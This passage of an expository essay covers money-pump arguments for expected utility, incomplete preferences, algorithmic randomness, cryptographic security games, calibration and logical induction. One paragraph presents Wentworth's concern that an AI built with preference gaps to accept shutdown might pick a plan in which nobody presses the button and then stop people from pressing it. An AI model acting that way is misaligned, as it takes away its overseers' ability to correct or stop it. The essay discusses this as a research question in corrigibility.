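where P(o) is the probability of o in that gamble and the sum runs over all the outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

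- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

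Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose someone is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, but prefers three lumps to one. Gustafsson turns these preferences into a cycle with three gambles that depend on the same chance event.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
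| G2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| G3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

G1 is as good as G2 in the first two events and better in the third, so this person should prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, they should prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, so the dean's second scheme works on them.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) turns a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais into a money pump for preferences that violate independence. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence because the second choice is the same as the first, except that the person must win a coin flip to get either option. In the pump, a person pays a penny before the flip to switch from the $1 million to the $5 million gamble, and if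 they win the flip, pays another penny to switch back.

Someone who looked ahead wouldn't pay the first penny, so Gustafsson uses a different scheme. The person starts with the 45% chance of $5 million. They know that if they win the flip, the trader will offer to swap their gamble for a certain $1 million, and that they will accept. Doing nothing now would therefore give them a 50% chance of $1 million, which they like less. They pay a penny to cancel the later offer, although they could have kept the gamble for free by refusing the swap.

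Gustafsson has only a near-pump for continuity, in which the trader almost certainly profits but may have to give up something in return. Someone who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed fee to remove a risk of death, however small. Gustafsson concedes that the principle this payment violates may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept.

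### Options that an agent cannot compare

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence in the theorem all assume completeness, so the case for expected utility depends heavily on that axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) considers a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person might prefer neither to the other, even with a dollar added to the egg. If they were indifferent between the egg and the album, they should prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley, like Gustafsson, calls this lack of a ranking a preferential gap.

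In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which conditions of rationality are needed before such examples show that preferences are incomplete. They also conclude that the examples need not make rational choice impossible, and arguably cause a problem only if preferences are complete. For example, someone who was indifferent between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, but preferred the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, would violate transitivity.

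Let A be the egg, B the album and A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't compare either of them with B. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A-minus. The agent may accept both trades, because it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

Unlike the dean's candidate, this agent could refuse either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps B. Its preferences haven't changed, and if A had never been available, it might still have chosen A-minus over B.

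Thornley shows that the policy never forces a forward-looking agent to choose against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive. If it did, the agent would have turned down X and would now have to reject Y, which is worse than X, and accept Z, which is worse than Y. But then every available option would be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X. The policy can't protect an agent with cyclic preferences in the same way, because the dean's candidate can keep A without paying only by refusing C despite preferring it to A.

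Gustafsson has a stronger pump against gaps. The trader makes four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

An agent that refuses every offer keeps the egg for free. Gustafsson argues that the agent should not refuse an offer if refusing might leave it worse off and can't lead to anything it prefers. At the last offer, the agent might keep the egg or pay for the album. Refusing the free album could therefore lead to paying for it, so the agent would take the free album. At the $2 offer, it might then either pay or refuse and take the free album later. Refusing the $1 offer could therefore lead to paying $2 or to getting the album. Since the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus $1, it pays the $1.

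Thornley's policy stops this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 will not pay $2, and an agent that has refused the free album will not pay for it, so refusing the first offer is safe. Gustafsson objects that what the agent turned down earlier is a sunk cost, so departing from the policy wouldn't be irrational. That may be right, but it gives the agent no reason to depart from a policy that has no downside by the agent's own preferences. Gustafsson's argument looks weak as a prediction about how capable agents with gaps would behave.

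A cruder policy, which Thornley attributes to John Wentworth, is to trade only for something one prefers to what one holds. This also avoids the loss, but it passes up gains. If the trader offers B for A and then A-plus (the egg and an extra dollar) for B, the agent refuses B and never gets the dollar. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule under which the agent looks ahead over whole plans and never follows one that is worse than another it could have followed. Petersen proves that agents with gaps who use this rule neither accept sure losses nor miss sure gains, including in a broad range of cases with uncertainty.

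| Agent | Ends with, if offered B and then A-minus | Ends with, if offered B and then A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences, looks ahead | A or B, whichever it ranks higher | A-plus or B, whichever it ranks higher |
| Gaps, accepts any trade it doesn't think worse | A, B or A-minus | A, B or A-plus |
| Gaps, trades only for what it prefers | A | A |
| Gaps, Petersen's rule | A or B | A-plus or B |
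| Refuses every trade | A | A |

Four of these five agents can't be made to pay for the egg they already had. One has a complete ranking, two have gaps in theirs, and the fourth passes trivially because it refuses every trade, whatever its preferences. Requiring agents to take sure gains rules out two of the four, leaving one with complete preferences and one without.

### Must an unexploitable agent maximise expected utility?

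Yudkowsky argues that an agent that doesn't visibly waste things it wants must look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so trading at inconsistent rates has lost her 3 apples. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that such examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs, and points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument.

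Thornley replies that none of the theorems usually cited establishes the link. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and the Dutch book theorem constrains credences, not preferences. Wald's theorem is about strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the title was wrong and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Petersen's proofs later partly supplied that case.

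A theorem of roughly the disputed kind exists for shopping. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) explains that a record of purchases and prices is free of money pumps exactly when it fits a shopper who maximises the utility of the goods minus their cost. The theorem doesn't cover gambles, however, and it shows only that some utility function fits the record, so the shopper's actual preferences could still have gaps.

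Wentworth and Lorell (2023) defend the link in *Why Not Subagents?*, concluding that a "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". Thornley objects that they consider only one rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, a version of the cautious trading that misses A-plus. Wentworth's reply to Petersen is harder to dismiss. He argues that an agent using Petersen's rule somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan.

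The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a gap. Give one copy of the agent a choice between A and B, and another copy a choice between B and A-minus. The first copy may take B and the second may take A-minus. No single utility function over these outcomes allows both choices, because it would require

u(B) ≥ u(A) > u(A-minus) ≥ u(B).

So the agent isn't designed as an expected-utility maximiser. But a copy that has turned down A will refuse A-minus from then on, as if it ranked B higher. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but either destination was acceptable at the outset. Petersen also proves that if the agent has options it can't compare, the rule may close some gaps when unforeseen options turn up, but never all of them.

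Thornley has proposed using preference gaps to build AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. Wentworth's practical worry is that if such a system picked a plan in which nobody pressed the button, it would then stop people from pressing it. When the goal is shutdown, what the system does after choosing matters more than what it might have chosen.

Avoiding every pump may also not be worth the effort. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds a computational reason for doubt, citing a 2022 result by Modibo Camara. For a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that both obey the axioms and maximise the function. An agent with such a utility function must either maximise it approximately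 and violate the axioms, or obey the axioms and perhaps do badly by its own standards.

Incomplete preferences may cause problems that no trader can exploit. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough set of options, an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy both independence and another plausible principle, which forbids preferring a gamble when none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the alternative. Suppose an agent can't decide whether to trade an orange for three apples, and also can't decide whether to trade an apple for three oranges. A coin flip between the two trades gains it one apple and one orange on average. On the usual way of extending incomplete preferences to gambles, it therefore prefers the flip to no trade, even though it doesn't prefer either trade to no trade.

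Even if unexploitable agents had to maximise expected utility, we could predict little about their behaviour from that alone. AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since some utility function ranks that history above all others. The May 2026 post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* argues that a utility function can depend on an agent's actions as well as the resources it ends up with. For example, a trading program could value profit but rank every history in which it tells a lie below every history in which it tells none.

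## Randomness, encryption and forecasts judged by bounded tests

A real reasoner can't be expected to resist a bookmaker with unlimited computing power, so some definitions in probability theory, cryptography and machine learning limit what the opponent can compute. This limit works very well for encryption and less well for forecasting.

### Sequences that no gambler can beat

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on a sequence of coin flips, one at a time and at even odds. The gambler can stake any part of their money on either result but can never go into debt. On one definition, the sequence is random if no betting strategy makes unlimited money under these rules.

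Mathematicians describe a strategy by a function d, which gives the gambler's capital after each possible history of results. If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, the odds are fair when

d(s) = ½ (d(s0) + d(s1))

for every history s, where s0 and s1 are that history followed by a 0 or a 1. A function with this property is called a martingale, and it succeeds on a sequence if the capital has no upper limit.

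For example, suppose 60% of the results are heads and the gambler always stakes a fifth of their capital on heads. Each head multiplies the capital by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8, so after 600 heads and 400 tails the $1 has grown to about $556 million. A sequence with this bias is therefore not random.

If every function counted as a strategy, no sequence would be random, because for any sequence some function bets everything on the correct result every time. The definition therefore allows only strategies that a program can compute in some sense. There are so few programs compared with infinite sequences that, with probability 1, none of these strategies succeeds against a fair coin.

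This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. On fair coin flips, the probability that the gambler's capital ever reaches K times its starting value is at most 1/K. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, explain how the same inequality can test a forecaster's claim about, for example, the share of visitors who will click on an advertisement. Someone bets against the claim at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the claim is true, the probability of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%, so a large profit is strong evidence that the claim is false.

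A weak class of gamblers gives a weak notion of randomness. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) mentions the decimal 0.123456789101112…, which David Champernowne built by writing out the whole numbers in order. In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Like PiBot's digits of π, this decimal defeats gamblers who only count how often blocks appear, but not those who compute the next digit.

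Which sequences count as random also depends on what it means for a program to compute a strategy. With a computable strategy, a program can calculate the gambler's capital after any history, and so also the next bet. Sequences that defeat all of these strategies are computably random. With a lower-semicomputable strategy, the program only has to produce rising estimates that approach the capital from below, without indicating how far off they are. Sequences that defeat every strategy in this larger class are Martin-Löf random, after the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. They are all computably random, but some computably random sequences can be beaten by a lower-semicomputable strategy.

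A single strategy in the larger class succeeds on every sequence that isn't Martin-Löf random. It uses a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, which an algorithm can list. A fair coin produces a sequence in Uₙ with probability at most 1/2ⁿ, and the sequences that aren't Martin-Löf random are exactly those that belong to every set. The gambler's capital after a history s is

D(s) = Σ P(the sequence is in Uₙ, given that it starts with s),

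where the sum runs over all n. The starting capital is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. If the sequence belongs to every set, each term eventually reaches 1, so the capital grows without limit. Nobody can actually bet this way, however. As Svozil explains, the size of the next bet depends on the difference between two capitals, and rising estimates of each don't reveal that difference.

These definitions capture randomness well, because people mostly want a random sequence to be unpredictable. But nobody can use them to certify from data that a sequence is random, since any finite record could be the start of a random sequence or of a very regular one.

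### No trader wins in every market

No computable strategy succeeds on every non-random sequence, because anyone who has the strategy's program can use it to compute a sequence that defeats it. Svozil applies this diagonal argument to trading. The argument covers any program that looks at past prices and always returns an exact number of shares to hold. A negative number means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. Anyone with the program can build a bad market for it by running it on the prices so far and then moving the price 10% in the direction that loses it money. If the program holds nothing, the price can move in either direction.

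In Svozil's example the price starts at 100. The trader holds one share, then goes short one share, then holds nothing.

| Period | Trader's position | Price | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 share | 100 to 90 | −10 |
| 2 | −1 share | 90 to 99 | −9 |
| 3 | none | 99 to 108.9 | 0 |

The trader has lost 19, and every further position will lose money too. Setting the prices doesn't require seeing the trader's orders. Given the trader's program, there is a program that computes the prices, so somebody could calculate any number of them before trading starts.

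The trader can protect itself only by holding nothing, which earns zero in every market. No computable trader can guarantee more than zero, so this vacuous strategy achieves the best possible guarantee.

The bad market is specific to one trader. No price path can defeat everybody, since a trader who is always long and one who is always short can't both lose on the same move. Conversely, Svozil also proves that if a program generates the prices and they change in every period, some computable trader profits from every move. The argument therefore rules out traders who profit in all markets, but not traders who profit in a particular kind of market they understand.

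Secret coin flips don't give the trader a guarantee either. If a fair coin flip decides whether each price move is up 10% or down 10%, any trader who can't see the future has an expected gain of zero, whether or not they randomise.

### Telling two encrypted messages apart

To define security against adversaries with limited time, cryptographers use a guessing game that descends from Goldwasser and Micali's work in the 1980s:

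1. A referee picks a secret key of n bits at random.
2. The adversary asks for encryptions of any texts, then submits two messages of equal length, such as HIRE and FIRE.
3. The referee flips a coin and encrypts one of the two.
4. The adversary may ask for more encryptions, then guesses which message it was.

The adversary's advantage is

|P(guesses FIRE, if the message was FIRE) − P(guesses FIRE, if the message was HIRE)|.

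An adversary that guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, one that is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1.

The game reveals faults that are easy to overlook, such as always encrypting the same text in the same way. If a cipher does this, the adversary can ask for an encryption of HIRE in the second step, compare it with the referee's message and win every time. A secure cipher therefore has to use fresh randomness, or something else that changes, for each message.

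The definition requires every polynomial-time adversary to have a negligible advantage, meaning one that falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction once the key length n is large enough. Requiring an advantage of exactly zero would be too strict. An adversary that tests t keys finds the right one with probability t/2ⁿ and can otherwise guess, so its advantage is about t/2ⁿ. For a trillion guesses at a 128-bit key, that is 3 in 10²⁷. Only a key at least as long as all the messages together can reduce the advantage to zero.

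The game is based on a general notion called computational indistinguishability, which later sections use in the theory of AI debate. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test can tell their outputs apart with more than a negligible advantage. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. If the generator is good, its output is computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. The string is still far from random in Martin-Löf's sense, because a gambler with unlimited time could try every seed against the first few hundred bits and then win every later bet.

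Defining security by an opponent suits encryption because a cipher's purpose is to keep attackers out. Cryptographers also require that the recipient can read the message, which rules out ciphers that are secure only because nobody can decrypt them. But the definition doesn't cover programmers' mistakes in using an algorithm, which no theorem about the algorithm can rule out. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions flaws of this kind that an AI model found in several major cryptographic libraries.

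### When a hardness assumption fails

Nobody has proved that a practical cipher meets the definition. A proof for any cipher whose key is shorter than its messages would also show that P differs from NP, which is still unproved. Cryptographers instead assume that some mathematical problem is hard and prove that any adversary that wins the guessing game can be converted into a program that solves it.

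HAWK is a recent case where the difficulty was overestimated. It is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking who sent a message, and its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. Its security rests on the difficulty of recognising when two high-dimensional grids of points, called lattices, have the same shape. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition held by NIST, the US standards body.

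In July 2026 Anthropic published a better attack. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in 60 hours while working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. It cuts the expected work needed to recover a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

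The attack still takes exponential time, so it doesn't count against HAWK under a definition based on polynomial time. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main selling point. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that this design was less secure than hoped, but the underlying mathematics had not failed. Ducas adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. HAWK's survival until this attack was probably weaker evidence of security than it looked.

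Another result from 2026 is very important in theory but has had very little practical effect so far. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, the family behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Its running time grows roughly like n to the log n, much more slowly than anyone had thought possible. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that two of the central problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Yet the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard key this way. Older attacks on these standards need far fewer operations, but still far too many to be feasible. The group expects the new attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum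 cryptography.

HAWK and the lattice result both support stating security for particular key sizes and amounts of computation, as Rogaway and Bellare do. These estimates still cover only known attacks. In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the details, but they note that the weaknesses have always existed, which means people had been relying on systems that were weaker than they thought.

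### Calibration and the opponent who controls the weather

Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, is a very limited test. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces that base rate every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

Although the test is weak, every deterministic forecaster fails it in the worst case. The diagonal argument used earlier for prices also works for weather. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

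Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated against such an opponent by randomising. The opponent may know the forecaster's rule and all past forecasts, but has to choose today's weather before seeing today's random draw. Suppose the forecaster flips a coin each morning to decide whether to forecast a 49% or 51% chance of rain. The opponent wants rain on the 49% days and sunshine on the 51% days, but can't tell them apart in time. If the opponent makes it rain on half of all days, it will rain on about half the days in each group, and both forecasts will be off by about one percentage point. If it rains more often, the forecaster can raise the forecasts.

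Sergiu Hart suggested a proof, using von Neumann's theorem about zero-sum games, that one randomised forecasting rule is nearly calibrated whatever the weather. In the game, the forecaster announces a chance of rain in whole percentages each day for some large fixed number of days. The opponent chooses the weather, and the opponent's payoff is the calibration error. If the opponent had to commit first to a way of choosing the weather, perhaps a random one, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percent, which would keep the error small on average. By von Neumann's theorem, the forecaster can do just as well by committing first to a randomised rule.

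Randomising helps the forecaster, although it didn't help the trader, because the forecaster is trying to be calibrated rather than to make a profit. When a fair coin decides the outcome, anyone can be calibrated by announcing 50%, even though no trader can expect to profit.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster is an expert. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if a test runs for a fixed number of days, uses only the daily forecasts and the weather, and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing can almost always pass it too.

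### Forecasts that efficient tests cannot refute

A forecaster who always announces the base rate is calibrated overall but can be miscalibrated within groups. Suppose it rains on half the days in the winter half of the year and on a tenth of the days in the summer half. A forecaster who always announces 30% is calibrated over the year, but is 20 points too low in winter and 20 points too high in summer. Multicalibration requires a forecaster to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, which here might include winter days.

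Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn this idea into a guessing game much like the one for encryption. A tester receives a case, such as a patient's file, and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a random draw using the forecaster's probability. The forecaster satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test A in a given class,

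|P(A accepts the case with its real outcome) − P(A accepts the case with a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

In the example, a test that accepts only rainy winter days accepts 25% of the real records. It accepts only 15% of the simulated ones, since half the days are in winter and the forecaster gives every day a 30% chance of rain. The test's advantage is 0.1, so the base-rate forecaster fails for any ε below 0.1.

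Dwork and colleagues define four versions of the game, which differ in what the tester can learn about the forecaster. Their example is a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival.

| Version | What the board sees, besides files and outcomes |
|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for each patient in the sample |
| Oracle access | Its prediction for any patient the board asks about, real or invented |
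| Code access | The program itself |

The no-access version essentially requires the average prediction to be right in every group. The sample-access version matches multicalibration, which is stricter. Suppose a program predicts a 10% chance of survival for half the patients and 50% for the other half, when every patient's chance is really 30%. The overall average is right, but a board that sees the predictions will notice that only 30% of the patients given a 50% chance survive.

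A forecaster that passes every test in the class always exists, and Dwork and colleagues show how to build one. Their method starts with any forecaster and searches the class for a test that can tell its simulated outcomes from real ones. If it finds one, it adjusts the forecasts in the direction the test indicates, for example by raising them in winter. Each correction brings the forecasts closer overall to the true probabilities, so the search must end after a limited number of rounds. The final forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities, because the search ends once no test in the class can tell simulated outcomes from real ones.

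The finished forecaster is at most about 1/ε² times as large as the tests it has to pass if testers have sample access, but the bound is exponential in 1/ε² if they have oracle access. Some steep growth is unavoidable under an assumption about how hard it is to count groups of mutually connected points in a network. Even simple tests can be very demanding when a tester can ask about any case, because the tester can use the forecaster's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query those programs, because records of past predictions allow much weaker checks.

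A forecaster can pass every efficient test and still be badly wrong. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which patients are which. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will pass, although each prediction is off by 50 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues consider this the best computationally feasible model of the situation. If a simple blood test could separate the two groups, predicting 50% for everyone would only restate the base rate, but it would still pass if the class of tests left out the blood test.

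## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm that meets it

A forecaster who faces only efficient tests can give patients a 50% chance of survival even when each patient's fate is already certain. Many mathematical questions are similar, because their answers already follow from the axioms but nobody has had time to work them out. Garrabrant and colleagues handle these questions similarly, by limiting what the opponent can compute.

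### Why probability theory leaves no room for mathematical doubt

A person may be unable to predict a computer's output because its input depends on a coin flip they haven't seen. Probability theory explains how they should update their prediction once they see the coin. But someone who knows both the program and its input may still be unsure of the output, because working it out takes time. Probability theory has no rules for how they should update their prediction as they think.

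The Dutch book arguments showed that coherence in its strictest form rules out doubt about even a far-off digit of π. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950. One source of the problem is the law that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1+1=2. Some later writers proposed enforcing this law only once somebody has proved that A implies B, but that leaves open which probabilities to use before then.

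Programs that read each other's code could benefit from such guidance. FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or it doesn't, but Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before it has found any proof.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program, however long it runs, can compute probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic that obey the laws of probability and assign probability 1 to every theorem. If such a program existed, it could go through the sentences in order and accept either each one or its negation, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always qualifies, and the program could find it by calculating the probabilities precisely enough. The accepted sentences would then form a consistent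 theory that answers every question in arithmetic, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such a theory. A program can at best produce a series of guesses that converge to suitable probabilities, without ever indicating how close they are.

A reasoner could instead start with computable probabilities that overlook some consequences of the axioms, and condition on each new theorem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that this works badly. The starting probabilities contain no correct hypothesis, and the reasoner's beliefs swing wildly as the theorems come in. Demski and Garrabrant suggest weakening the ban on Dutch books so that a reasoner only has to withstand bets that somebody could find quickly.

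### Markets, theorems and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues set up a stock market for mathematical statements. A market is a sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day, and a program must be able to compute the sequence. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1. If P₅(φ) = 0.3, anyone can buy or sell shares in the sentence φ for 30 cents on day 5. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

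One can picture the reasoner's beliefs as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills in one column a day, which separates what it believes now from what it could work out later. For example, anyone can find out whether a long sum "1+1+…+1" is even, but they have to count the ones first.

A deductive process releases theorems day by day. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each including the one before. In the main example, Dₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner's task is to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

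A world assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Until the process releases something that settles the 87,653rd digit of π, worlds where that digit is a 7 and worlds where it isn't are both plausible, although only one answer is mathematically possible. The definition of exploitation uses only plausible worlds, much as Pettigrew suggested for ordinary Dutch books, so a reasoner doesn't count as exploitable just because it lacks logical omniscience.

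A trader has a strategy for each day that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. The strategy can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. In one example, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader pays a net $2.47, and the value of the deal depends on which of these sentences are true in a given world.

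| Is 1+1=2 true? | Is Goldbach's conjecture true? | Value of the shares | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $3 | $0.53 |
| Yes | No | $4 | $1.53 |
| No | Yes | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| No | No | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Once the deductive process releases "1+1=2", the last two rows stop being plausible. The trader is then guaranteed a profit without knowing anything about Goldbach's conjecture.

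A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so each trader can use more computation on later days. The criterion could also be defined with a different time limit. If traders had to finish within about n² steps, for example, the criterion would be easier to meet. Markets could then run faster, but the criterion would guarantee less about their prices.

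### Unlimited gain at limited risk

Let T₁ + … + Tₙ stand for everything a trader holds after n days, including cash, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value of those holdings in world W. A trader exploits a market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a limit to how far the trader can be in debt in any plausible world, but for any sum of money, on some day the trader is worth more than that in some plausible world.

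Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 100, then on day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 and could still lose all of it in some plausible world. From day 100 onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is 50 cents ahead on each share. Its net worth is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000, and it keeps growing. Since the trader has never had more than $49.50 at risk, it exploits the market.

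The result would be different for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, because worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false would both remain plausible forever. A trader that bought one share a day at 50 cents would have unlimited gains if the sentence is true but unlimited losses if it is false, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

A trader can exploit a market without buying shares in any sentence that the deductive process ever confirms. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither one alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. After the process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever, gaining at least $5 each time.

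A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the criterion as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. It is weaker because the bookmaker has to find its bets in polynomial time, and because a finite gain, however large, doesn't count as exploitation.

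### A trader that profits from indecision

The criterion prevents the endless swings that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Suppose a sentence's price keeps falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60. A trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 40 cents and sell it when the price next exceeds 60, making at least 20 cents each time.

A trader that buys whenever the price is low might buy 10 shares and sell them, then buy and sell 100, then 1,000. It would profit from every round, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it wouldn't exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have their trader track its holdings and keep them between zero and one share. The rules also forbid strategies that change abruptly at a particular price, for reasons explained below. In this example, the trader therefore starts to buy below 45 cents and buys more as the price falls,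 until it holds a full share at 40 cents. It sells in the same gradual way between 55 and 60 cents.

| Price | Trade | Shares held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | buys 0.2 | 0.2 | −8.8 cents |
| 38 cents | buys 0.8 | 1 | −39.2 cents |
| 57 cents | sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −16.4 cents |
| 61 cents | sells 0.6 | 0 | +20.2 cents |

To see that this trader's risk is limited, compare each trade with one at exactly 50 cents. If every trade had been at that price, the trader would have spent 50 cents for each share it still holds, which is at most 50 cents altogether. In fact it saves at least 5 cents on every share it buys and earns at least 5 cents extra on every share it sells. The shares it holds can't be worth less than nothing, so in every world

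net worth ≥ −$0.50 + $0.05 × (total number of shares traded).

The trader can therefore never be more than 50 cents in debt. If the price keeps swinging, the number of shares traded and the trader's net worth both grow without limit. The strategy for day n repeats the same few lines n times, so a program can write it down quickly.

The class of efficient traders contains one like this for every sentence and every pair of thresholds. Therefore, if a market satisfies the criterion, the price of each sentence must converge to a limit. This result, the convergence theorem, applies to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove as well as to theorems.

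### Why strategies must be continuous

The market's prices and trades on a given day depend on each other. This circularity becomes an obstacle when sentences can refer to the market itself. Since the market is a program, and arithmetic can describe programs, we can use a technique of Gödel's to write a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

If traders could react to the exact price, one of them could make the reasoner lose at every possible price by buying χ when it costs less than 50 cents and selling it otherwise. At any price below 50 cents, χ is true, so the trader gains more than 50 cents per share. At 50 cents or more, χ is false, so the trader keeps everything it received for a worthless share.

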